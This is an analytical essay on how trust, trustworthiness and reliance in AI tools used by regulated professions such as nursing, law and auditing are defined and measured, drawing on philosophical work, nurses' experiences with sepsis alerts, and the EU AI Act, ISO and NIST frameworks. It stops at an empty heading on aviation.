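# Trust as a measure of success for AI in regulated professions: definitions and measurement

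## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance: the terms and why they come apart

A regulated profession, such as medicine, nursing, law, auditing, surveying or commercial flying, is an occupation whose members must hold a licence or registration and can face discipline when their work falls below set standards. These professionals increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI), software that does tasks which usually need human intelligence. In American hospitals, AI systems flag patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and draft consultation notes. Regulators and professional bodies often name trust as an aim of their AI policies, and firms and researchers report trust scores as results.

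The word "trust" can refer to what a person thinks of a system, what the person does with it, or what the system is actually like. These often change together, but a measure of one can rise while the others stay the same or fall, so anyone who sets trust as a target has to choose among them.

### The terms

Most research on trust in AI borrows its definition from management studies. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another". The trusting party expects the other to do something important to it, whether or not it can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so trust applies only where something is at stake. Willingness to take a risk is a state of mind, distinct from actually taking the risk.

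The same model separates trust from the reasons for it. People judge another person's ability (skill in some domain), benevolence (wanting to do good to the truster for reasons other than profit) and integrity (keeping to principles that the truster accepts). These can vary separately, so a senior colleague may be skilled and honest but have no attachment to a junior who is deciding whether to admit a mistake. Together, the three judgements make up perceived trustworthiness, and they may be mistaken. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, so two people who judge a colleague alike can trust that colleague to different degrees.

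In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and allowed the agent to be a machine. They wrote that trust in automation is based on performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Some philosophers hold that people can only rely on software, not trust it, because it has no goodwill. People nevertheless talk and act as if they trust it, and researchers try to measure this attitude.

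Trustworthiness, as distinct from perceived trustworthiness, consists of the actual properties of a system, and of those responsible for it, that would justify trust. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) calls a system trustworthy in a given scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements there. A tool that reads adult chest X-rays well may therefore be trustworthy for adults but not for infants. Engineers can build in reliability, but *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) points out that they cannot program trust, because it depends on impressions that people form, often from slight or irrelevant cues.

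Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Lee and See put it at the end of a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Trust is one link in this chain, and workload, time, self-confidence and workplace rules affect the later links.

### Relying without trusting, and trusting without relying

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports her saying that nurses had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the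 blood, although doing so could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs, and the test came back negative.

The medical center disputed her description, saying that it recommends such protocols but doesn't require them, and that it disciplines nurses for an override only when the decision is blatantly against standards of care. One false alarm is also poor evidence about a screening system, since all such systems produce some. But whichever account of the rules is right, she acted against her own opinion, and a log of responses to alerts would have counted her as a user who followed the system.

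Her position may not be rare. National Nurses United, a union that has taken a side in this dispute, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 percent said that AI had prompted them towards choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 31 percent said they could not override the system and another 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, the intensive care nurse Elven Mitchell estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (early 2026). Mayer and colleagues had described the general pattern among people, who can cooperate without trust because of controls or a lack of alternatives.

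People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A pilot with full confidence in the autopilot may fly a late change of approach by hand because reprogramming would take longer than the manoeuvre. Using minutes of autopilot use as a measure of trust would understate how much that pilot trusts it.

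Self-reports can mislead in the same way. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

### When trust is warranted

More trust is not in itself an improvement, because people can trust a bad system and distrust a good one. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines the kind of trust worth having.

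They begin with risk. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score risks a default, and an applicant risks losing a loan that he deserves. Trust is involved only if each sees the bad outcome as both unwelcome and possible. One system can also expose several people to quite different losses. In Beebe's case, the nurse acted on the alert and the patient gave the blood. A claim that "users trust the system" therefore doesn't establish whether the people who bear the harm trust it.

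Jacovi and colleagues argue that all trust in AI is trust in some contract, by which they mean a behaviour, promised or implied, that the person expects of the system. Examples include accuracy, privacy and equal treatment of different groups. They also argue that anyone discussing trust in AI should state which contract they mean.

The Scientific American report gives an example from a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where a sepsis flag led a charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The nurse Adam Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter, feared that her failing kidneys could not handle the fluid, and refused. A physician then ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding volume. The order to give fluids depended on two contracts, "this patient shows signs of sepsis" and "the standard treatment is safe for this patient",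 and a system may keep the first without covering the second.

Jacovi and colleagues define trust in a model's correctness narrowly, as having access to the pattern that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They imagine a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, which is no better than chance. Suppose an explanation reveals that the model does well on one group of loan applicants and badly on another. The user now knows when to follow it, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

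An AI model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. A person trusts the model to that contract if he or she perceives it as trustworthy in that respect and accepts vulnerability to what it does. The trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does. Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but the interface does not make the predictions correct. A user who trusts the model because of its interface would trust it just as much if the predictions got worse.

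That thought leads to a test in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with a flawless source of answers.
3. Measure trust again.

The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust is warranted. If radiologists rate their trust in a tool at six out of seven, and still rate it at six after an experimenter cuts the tool's accuracy from 95 to 70 percent, they based their rating on something other than accuracy.

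The test is hard to run. People can respond only to changes they can notice, so an unchanged score may come from users who ignore performance or from users who never learn which outputs were wrong. These problems need different remedies. It would also be unethical to degrade a live diagnostic tool to see whether doctors notice, so researchers are left with simulations and the changes that software updates bring. Jacovi and colleagues themselves described methods for evaluating warranted trust as underdeveloped.

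Trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's capability; Lee and See call an excess overtrust and a shortfall distrust. Trust can be calibrated without being warranted, although Jacovi and colleagues treat the two terms as near equivalents. For example, a lawyer may have high confidence in an excellent research tool only because its prose is elegant. That confidence matches the tool's capability but isn't caused by it, so the lawyer will have no warning if the next version is worse. The three-step test is closer to what Lee and See call resolution, the degree to which trust changes when capability changes. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability between systems produce only small differences in trust.

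Jacovi and colleagues divide the causes of warranted trust into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic trust arises when a user understands how the system actually reached its answer and finds that the reasoning matches their own idea of how to make such a decision, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from outward evidence, such as a doctor's long record of correct diagnoses or degree from a rigorous school. For AI, this evidence includes test results, records from working use, certificates, and the opinion of an expert who has examined the system.

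Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation behind it. The test cases must resemble the cases users will encounter, conditions must not have changed since the evaluation, and the metric must capture the contract in question. Intrinsic trust requires the user to know what sound reasoning looks like, so a layperson who lacks that knowledge about scans gains nothing from seeing the reasoning, however simple it is. A radiologist can have either kind of trust, while the patient depends almost entirely on outward evidence.

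### Trust in persons: what regulation already supplies

Clients of the professions have always been in that patient's position, and regulation exists partly to help them. Before granting a licence, a body with legal authority confirms that the applicant has the required education and has passed the required examinations. A duty of care obliges the professional to use the skill that a client can reasonably expect of a competent practitioner. The regulator can discipline members by restricting, suspending or removing them. Liability lets an injured client claim compensation.

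Clients can therefore trust a role without knowing the person in it. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the title. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, the grounds for trust are ability, benevolence and integrity. The licence is evidence of ability, legal and ethical duties towards the client partly substitute for benevolence, and the threat of discipline gives a reason to expect integrity. The model also implies that some apparent trust in doctors or auditors is confidence in the controls around them, because sanctions reduce the client's exposure.

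These arrangements can fail. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but the sign they went by did not reflect any competence. Durán and Pozzi describe trust in a person as reliance plus an "extra factor" such as responsibility, commitment or goodwill. A patient can therefore rightly feel betrayed by a doctor who fails in that commitment, whereas a driver has no claim to loyalty from a car that will not start.

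A regulator can strike off a doctor who misuses an AI diagnostic tool, but the tool has no registration to lose and no duty to the patient. The professional who acted on its output remains accountable for the result. Users may trust a system because they trust the company that made it, but Jacovi and colleagues class that as trust in people, outside their definition of warranted trust in AI. A patient's trust in a doctor, the doctor's trust in a tool and their trust in the tool's maker are separate attitudes, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

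### Four readings of "trust" as a measure of success

When a regulator or firm judges an AI system by trust, it may mean any of four things. A hospital's sepsis alert can do well on one of them and badly on another.

On the *ratings* reading, the system succeeds if people say they trust it. The hospital would survey its nurses and report the average rating. This reading comes closest to the definitions of trust as an attitude, but the ratings also reflect perceived trustworthiness, which may be inaccurate, so the average could be high even if the alert misses most cases.

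The *use* reading counts how many nurses respond to the alert, and how often. Use is easy to log, but the count is inflated when people have to use the system. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for somebody who can override the hospital's AI scheduling system and then works the shift she had asked not to work. The use reading would count every such shift as a success.

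On the *properties* reading, the system succeeds if it has the features on an agreed list, whatever the nurses think of it. The best-known list is in the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, which set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. People must be able to oversee the system and make their own decisions, and somebody must answer for its results. The system itself must be safe and hard to disrupt, protect personal data, be open about how it works, treat different groups fairly, and take account of its effects on society and the environment. Assurance, meaning evidence from testing, audit or certification, can show whether a system meets such requirements, but not how people use it afterwards. Nurses may ignore a correct alert or follow one of the few that are wrong.

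The *match* reading compares reliance with reliability. People should act on the output when it is correct and set it aside when it is not, which has to be checked case by case. Suppose that 50 of 100 alerts are correct and a nurse acts on 50 chosen at random. She relies on the system as often as it is correct, but on average she follows 25 false alarms (over-reliance) and dismisses 25 real ones (under-reliance). Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors.

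People can rely on a system when it is correct and still do so for bad reasons. For example, a nurse who accepts every alert from a system that happens to be correct all month has a perfect record, but whether her trust is warranted depends on what she would do if an update made the alerts worse.

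## Arguments over whether trust is the right aim

A hospital or regulator that adopts trust as an aim assumes that people can trust an AI system at all, and usually that more trust would be better. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

People need trust because they cannot guard everything they care about. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier gives the example of a stamp collection, which its owner can't always watch and so must sometimes leave with someone else. For Baier, trusting that person means relying on their goodwill, not merely on their habits or their fear of the consequences. In *Trust*, a later series of lectures, she adds a belief in the person's competence.

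*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) builds on this distinction. A burglar who has seen a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but nobody would say that he trusts her. A man with a chronic illness both relies on and trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Hatherley argues that the patient, unlike the burglar, believes that his doctor cares about his interests, and that his trust places her under an obligation, so he can blame her if she neglects it. An AI system has no motives, and it makes little sense to blame one. If it makes a fatal misdiagnosis, people ask whether its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital is responsible.

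Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, who reject this kind of argument, set it out in three lines:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the person who trusts it, or keeps moral obligations to that person.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

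If this argument is right, AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because the terms don't apply to them, just as colours don't apply to numbers. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" for this reason.

The philosopher Mark Ryan reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a longer definition, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarised. People who trust someone to do something are confident that the person will do it, think the person competent, are vulnerable to what the person does and may feel betrayed if the person fails. Accounts of trust differ over the trusted person's motive. Motive doesn't matter on the rational account, but the affective account requires goodwill and the normative account requires a commitment to the relationship. AI can meet only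 the rational account, which Ryan regards as a description of reliance. Ryan and Hatherley both prefer the term "reliable AI".

Hatherley also sees a practical danger if AI becomes more accurate than doctors. Doctors would have to defer to it, and patients would depend on something that cannot care about them or owe them anything. A campaign to raise patients' trust in AI could then weaken the doctor-patient relationship, which patients value for its own sake. If AI instead remains a tool like a stethoscope, patients will go on trusting the doctor who interprets its output.

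### Replies to the category objection

One reply is that the first premise assumes a disputed theory of trust. Mainz (2023) objects in *Medical AI* that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents implies the opposite conclusion about medical AI. Other philosophers define trust without mentioning motives, for example as a willingness to rely on a system without gathering more information about what it can do. Zanotti and colleagues doubt that such definitions distinguish trust from reliance. They also think it fruitless to pick a theory of human trust and then ask whether AI fits it.

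Zanotti and colleagues ask what use the word "trustworthy" has when people apply it to AI. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. It may do very well in testing yet perform much worse on dark skin because its developers had too few images of it. It may also be impossible to reconstruct how the software reached a diagnosis, or unclear who is responsible for a wrong one. Zanotti and colleagues want a word that covers these problems as well as accuracy, so they propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. Both require the trusted party to be reliable and the person at risk to have some further assurance. In people this assurance comes from goodwill or obligation, and in AI it comes from features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight.

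The failure on dark skin is their weakest example, since a tool that misses cancers in some patients is unreliable for those patients. The other two problems support their argument better, because a tool could be accurate for everyone and still leave nobody answerable for its mistakes.

Functional accounts of trustworthiness challenge the second premise. A heart or a knife can work as it should or fail to, although neither has intentions. On these accounts, an AI system's function gives it obligations, and it is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to fulfil them. Suppose a manufacturer designs a cancer detector to crash whenever it encounters an ordinary tumour. The detector works as designed, but people keep making cancer detectors because the devices find tumours, so this one fails by the standard of its kind. Functional accounts therefore explain how a machine can fall short of what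 it ought to do, but they don't give it a duty in Hatherley's sense, because nobody could hold the machine to account.

A third group accepts the conclusion and considers whom people should trust instead. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) holds that trust helps people cope with vulnerability because the trusted party can respond to it. Present AI systems cannot, so people should trust those who can respond and take responsibility. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (2025), similarly separate the technical task of building reliable systems from the responsibility of the people who design, develop and deploy them.

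Trust scores are still meaningful if the category objection is right. Nurses have some attitude to a sepsis alert, and renaming that attitude "confidence" would not change their survey answers. But the objection affects how to interpret those answers. If 70 percent of patients say they trust a hospital's AI, some may mean that they expect it to be accurate, and others that they expect the hospital to look after them if it isn't. Only the second group trusts anyone in Baier's sense, and answers to a question about "the AI" don't show which group a patient is in.

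### Well-placed trust and well-placed refusal

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has questioned whether more trust is the right aim, even between people. She argues that trusting the untrustworthy does harm, so the better aim is to place trust well, which includes refusing it to those who don't deserve it.

Suppose a professional body wants 80 percent of its members to trust the AI tools they work with. One law firm has an excellent research tool, and another has a tool that invents cases. If both firms reach 80 percent, the body will record two successes, even though trust at the second firm should be near zero. The right target for each firm depends on how good its tool is, so someone has to assess the tool before setting the target. That assessment gives the body the information it most needed, and the trust score then adds only whether the lawyers have recognized how good or bad their tool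 is.

On O'Neill's view, a refusal can also be a success. The Nevada nurse's refusal to give fluids to a dialysis patient would lower measured compliance with the hospital's AI, but a hospital should want its staff to refuse in such a case.

Well-placed trust is a harder aim to pursue than a higher trust score, because it requires evidence that people can use when deciding what to trust. Telling patients to trust wisely will achieve little if the outward signs they rely on are poor indicators of trustworthiness.

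### When "trustworthy" means everything good

Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, analysed roughly 100 AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and research bodies to find out what they mean by trustworthiness. The guidelines link it to transparency, reliability, safety, privacy, fairness, accountability, human oversight, environmental well-being and even economic growth. No single principle appears in all of them as the basis of trustworthiness. Reinhardt concludes that the term is turning into a label for whatever people consider good, and that researchers cannot use such a label.

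The main problem is that the principles can conflict. A hospital might have to choose between a tool whose maker publishes detailed records of its training data and one whose maker withholds them to protect patients' privacy. Each is more trustworthy than the other in one respect, and the guidelines rarely explain how to weigh the two. A developer can then satisfy the convenient principles, neglect the rest and still call its product trustworthy. Reinhardt suggests shortening the list or ranking its items, and leaves open whether to give up the word.

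Reinhardt's objection is a problem for Zanotti and colleagues, who defend the word "trustworthy" because it covers more than accuracy, but decline to give a complete list of what it covers. People learn less from hearing that a system is trustworthy when the word covers more. But a broad word can still be useful as a heading. "Healthy" covers blood pressure, eyesight and much else, and doctors measure these separately. Reinhardt's argument is therefore stronger against a single trustworthiness score or badge than against a list whose items an assessor tests and reports one by one.

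Reinhardt also found that most guidelines value trust as a means to something else, usually the benefits that AI adoption is supposed to bring. They tend to assume that developers can produce trust by building trustworthy systems, but people may not trust a system even when it deserves trust. An organisation whose real aim is adoption may then look for other ways to raise trust.

### What happens when someone rewards the score

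Suppose that a regulator, a hospital buyer or a firm's own managers reward developers for a high trust score. Two routes lead to a higher score:

- **Through reliability:** the system makes fewer errors, users notice, and they rate it higher.
- **Through presentation:** the system sounds more assured, looks more polished or speaks in a pleasant voice, and users rate it higher although it makes as many errors as before.

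As a rough model,

change in score = *a* × change in reliability + *b* × change in presentation,

where *a* stands for how strongly ratings respond to real reliability and *b* for how strongly they respond to presentation. A developer who wants the largest rise for the least money will spend on whichever route is cheaper per point. Better presentation often costs less than better accuracy, and users see it at once.

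Suppose a firm tests two updates to a legal research tool. The first halves the number of false citations, but few lawyers look up every citation, so the average trust rating rises only from 5.0 to 5.1 out of seven. The second makes the prose more fluent without reducing false citations, and the rating rises to 5.5. If the firm releases whichever version scores higher, it will release the second. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending to deceive users.

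Reinhardt argues that a voice or a face can make a virtual assistant easier to trust but is no evidence that the assistant is trustworthy. It may even make the assistant less trustworthy, because nobody should lure people into trusting.

The argument holds only if *b* is well above zero, which experiments would have to test, and *a* is small. It fails where users get quick, clear feedback on errors. A doctor who dictates notes sees a wrong word within seconds, so if a dictation tool gets one word in five wrong, only making it more accurate will raise its score for long. Feedback is much poorer for a tool that estimates the risk of a cancer returning within five years. Feedback can also be one-sided. When a scanning tool raises a false alarm, the next test usually exposes the mistake, but when it misses a tumour and the patient goes home, the radiologist may never hear about it.

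Presentation can also be informative. If a system expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong, a user who responds to its tone is responding to its reliability. A regulator could also require a minimum level of tested accuracy before considering any trust score. That would prevent a bad tool from succeeding on presentation alone, although developers who had met the standard would still have more reason to improve a tool's presentation than its accuracy.

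Low trust can also do harm, because patients lose out when staff ignore a good tool. In *AI-mediated healthcare and trust*, Alonso, Astobiza and Ortega Lozano (2025) describe lack of trust as a significant barrier to the use of AI in healthcare. They warn against excessive and blind trust but also want research to support "trust-enhancing technologies", and they note that human-like qualities can raise trust by creating an emotional connection. A designer could use such qualities to raise trust in a tool whether or not it was any good. A hospital whose nurses ignore a well-tested alert has good reason to survey them about it, but the survey becomes risky when someone's contract or bonus depends on the result.

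### Trust as doing without checks

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. In the best case, the system's trustworthiness leads a person to believe, with justification, that it is trustworthy, and so to monitor it less.

They imagine four doctors with the same diagnostic tool. The first has used it many times, learned what errors it tends to make and discussed how it works with the engineers, and now rarely checks it. The second also has good grounds for thinking it useful but still checks it, because it makes mistakes that a skilled doctor ought to catch. The third rarely checks it, but only because colleagues praised it or its interface is pleasant. The fourth started the job a few days ago, has no grounds for trusting the tool and checks everything. Counting checks would not distinguish the first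 doctor from the third, although only the first has good grounds for checking so rarely.

If trust means doing without checks, it is in tension with the duties of a regulated profession. A professional who answers for a result is normally expected to examine the evidence behind it, and auditors call the habit of questioning evidence "professional scepticism". A rise in trust among auditors may therefore mean that they have become less diligent. A rise in trust may also be a sign of overwork, since a doctor who has no time to check looks the same in the records as one who sees no need.

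The conflict is less severe if checking comes in degrees. An auditor might examine every output of a new tool, then a sample once it has a good record, and all of them again after an update. *Baier's Hume*, a chapter on Baier's work, lists both constantly testing the trusted person and refusing to check at all for fear of giving offence among her "pathologies" of trust. An auditor might also avoid checking software for fear of offending the senior partner who bought it.

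Ferrario and Loi's own answer is to change the object of trust from the AI system to the doctor and system together. They describe a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about a skin lesion but hesitates to overrule it, because it is more accurate on average than doctors of the same experience. An explanation tool then shows that the parts of the image that most influenced the system lie far from the lesion, so the dermatologist rejects the system's answer. The explanation does not make the system more reliable. It helps the dermatologist monitor the system more closely, which means trusting it less under Ferrario and Loi's definition. But the doctor and system together become more reliable, so the patient has more reason to trust the pair. The public can therefore trust AI in medicine only if it can trust at least some doctors to monitor the AI rather than trust it completely.

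A regulator that wanted patients' trust to rise might therefore want doctors' trust to stay moderate, and a figure that averaged the two groups would hide the difference. The same question applies to oversight of the professionals themselves. Ferrario and Loi recall O'Neill's warning, in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, that ever tighter institutional control can damage the trust it is meant to restore, because control expresses a lack of trust. Reinhardt is more willing to accept that damage. Liberal democracies already depend on checks and balances, a form of organised distrust, and AI may need binding standards and compulsory audits more than public confidence.

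### Good and bad reasons

People can trust a trustworthy system, or distrust an untrustworthy one, for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness. Bioethicists have sorted the possibilities for medical AI into eight classes, according to whether the person trusts the system, whether it is trustworthy, and whether the person's reason bears on its trustworthiness.

| Attitude and reason | Trustworthy system | Untrustworthy system |
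|---|---|---|
| Trust, relevant reason | It did well in rigorous trials | One recommendation matched the guidelines, so the doctor trusts the rest |
| Trust, irrelevant reason | It is convenient to use | Its maker advertises aggressively |
| Distrust, relevant reason | One recommendation broke with the guidelines, so the doctor dismisses it altogether | Its developers used no data from the patient's ethnic group |
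| Distrust, irrelevant reason | The user believes a conspiracy theory about the maker | The same theory happens to put the user off a bad tool |

Of the eight cases, only trust based on the trials and distrust based on the missing data are sound. A trust survey would count all four cases of trust as successes, including the two in which the system is bad. Comparing trust with trustworthiness works better, but it would still pass two people who were right by luck and whose attitudes would stay the same if the system changed.

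### Where argument runs out

Zanotti and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about what "trust" means and which relationships are examples of it. Nobody can therefore settle the matter by testing each definition against agreed cases. A regulator doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree, but it must say whose trust it wants, and in whom or what.

Argument can also show that a higher trust score is not in itself evidence of a better system, because one coherent case in which presentation alone raises the score is enough to prove the point. It cannot show how common such cases are among working doctors and lawyers, or how large *a* and *b* are for a particular tool. Ferrario and Loi accept a similar limit on their claim that explanations make the doctor and system more reliable together. They propose testing the claim by measuring how accurately professionals decide when they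 use explanations.

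## What laws and technical standards mean by trustworthy AI

Lawmakers and standards bodies have mostly avoided the dispute over whether anyone can trust a machine. They treat trustworthiness as a quality of the system, usually defined by a list of properties, and ask the maker to show that the system has those properties. Such a list can measure success only if somebody also decides what evidence counts and how good a system has to be.

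In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines that describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The group derived the guidelines' seven requirements from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (openness about what a system is for and how it reaches its results). In 2020, it turned the requirements into a questionnaire that organisations could use to assess their own systems. One question is whether the organisation has a procedure to keep users from over-relying on the system. A hospital could answer yes because its manual contains a warning, even if its doctors follow wrong advice as often as before. The guidelines have no legal force, but they shaped the law that followed.

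### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, aims to promote "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 1). According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law ensures that Europeans "can trust what AI has to offer". The Act defines dozens of terms but not "trustworthy", so readers have to infer its meaning from the requirements for "high-risk" systems, those whose uses can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights.

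Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and inform users. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable". Neither article sets a numerical threshold. A diagnostic tool that finds 95 percent of tumours and one that finds 85 percent could both comply if their providers declared the figures and justified them as appropriate.

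Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to addressing reliance. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how often users follow wrong output, or to keep that rate below a set level. A notice on the login screen might make a radiologist aware of automation bias without changing how often they follow wrong output.

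The duty also concerns only the people whom the organisation using the system assigns to oversee it. Suppose a European hospital bought a sepsis alert like the one Melissa Beebe followed against her own judgement. The maker could provide an override button, and the hospital could let only physicians press it. The system would then allow human oversight, but a nurse in Beebe's position would still have to follow the alert or find a physician.

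These provisions don't apply yet, so nobody knows how well they work. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force six days before that date, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, says the provisions will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The later date covers products under EU safety law, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

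Many professional tools will remain outside the requirements even then. Software that helps a judge research and interpret the law counts as high-risk, but the same software in a law firm usually doesn't. A surveyor's valuation model is not on the high-risk list either.

### Definitions in technical standards

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. According to its notes, the relevant characteristics depend on the context and can include reliability, security, privacy and transparency. The definition requires evidence, but stakeholders' expectations set the required level of performance. A sepsis alert that verifiably catches six cases in ten could meet a hospital's expectations but not those of patients who assume that it catches nearly all of them, and the definition doesn't specify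 whose expectations count.

In *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues rewrite an almost identical definition from an earlier ISO/IEC report. They call trustworthiness an attribute that observers assign to a system when it meets their expectations. In their example, a robot pours water awkwardly, and an observer who expected smooth, human-like movements becomes less certain that it will succeed and judges it less trustworthy. Their model may describe well how people form such judgements, but the new definition drops the requirement of verification and describes perceived trustworthiness. A clumsy robot that never spills would score worse than a graceful one that sometimes does, so a regulator who adopted this definition could end up rewarding systems for how they appear.

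The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

In its voluntary framework, NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, so clear explanations cannot make up for a tool's wrong answers. NIST also acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict, and it leaves the choice of metrics and their thresholds to human judgement.

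The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities assume that the system meets the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise (a "presumption of conformity"). These standards could therefore give "appropriate accuracy" a practical meaning. But a general standard can hardly set one figure for both CV-sorting software and cancer detection, and the Commission mainly asked for methods of choosing, measuring and declaring accuracy. Bisconti and colleagues add that experts still disagree about the components of trustworthiness. "Transparency", for example, can mean telling people what a system is for or making its inner workings intelligible.

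| Text | What counts as evidence | Threshold | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 guidelines | Answers to a questionnaire | None | The organisation itself |
| AI Act | Risk file, test results, technical documentation | "Appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk, without figures | The provider, for most stand-alone systems; an outside body for many medical devices |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Anything that verifies that the system meets expectations | Whatever stakeholders expect | Not specified |
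| NIST framework | Documented tests and monitoring | Each organisation chooses its own | The organisation itself |
| European standards | Proof that the provider followed the standard | Mostly methods, with few fixed levels | Committees write them; the provider or an outside body applies them |

### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Act sorts systems by risk and allows a high-risk system onto the market once its risks are acceptable. It then treats that system as trustworthy, and EU policy counts on citizens to trust and use it. Drawing on a review of research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, Laux and colleagues conclude that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and is overselling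 what its law can do. They doubt that the EU can engineer citizens' trust, and warn that actual trust may not match the trustworthiness of the systems in use.

The skin-cancer software that does worse on dark skin shows why the two ideas differ. Suppose it misses 5 percent of cancers overall, fewer than most dermatologists, but 15 percent of those on dark skin. An assessor might accept the risk because the tool would save lives on balance. A patient with dark skin wants to know whether to rely on it for her own diagnosis, and she can't judge that from the net benefit across all patients. The AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias, so a careful assessor might reject this tool. But the assessor would still be weighing some people's losses against other people's gains, and those who bear the losses may not take part in the decision.

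The best reply is that a public authority can decide whether a risk is acceptable. It cannot certify that a citizen's trust is justified in every respect, but it can keep dangerous products off the market and withdraw approval when a product gets worse. These controls give people who cannot examine a system themselves a reason to rely on it. Jacovi and colleagues accept this kind of outward evidence as a basis for warranted trust. Airline passengers depend on it too, though few know the certification rules.

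This reply works only if the evaluation is demanding and the evaluator is credible, so it is weaker when makers assess their own systems against levels they chose. It is also a better defence of the Act's requirements than of the promise attached to them, because people may take a conformity mark to mean that they don't need to check a system's output.

### Aviation: evidence in proportion to reliance

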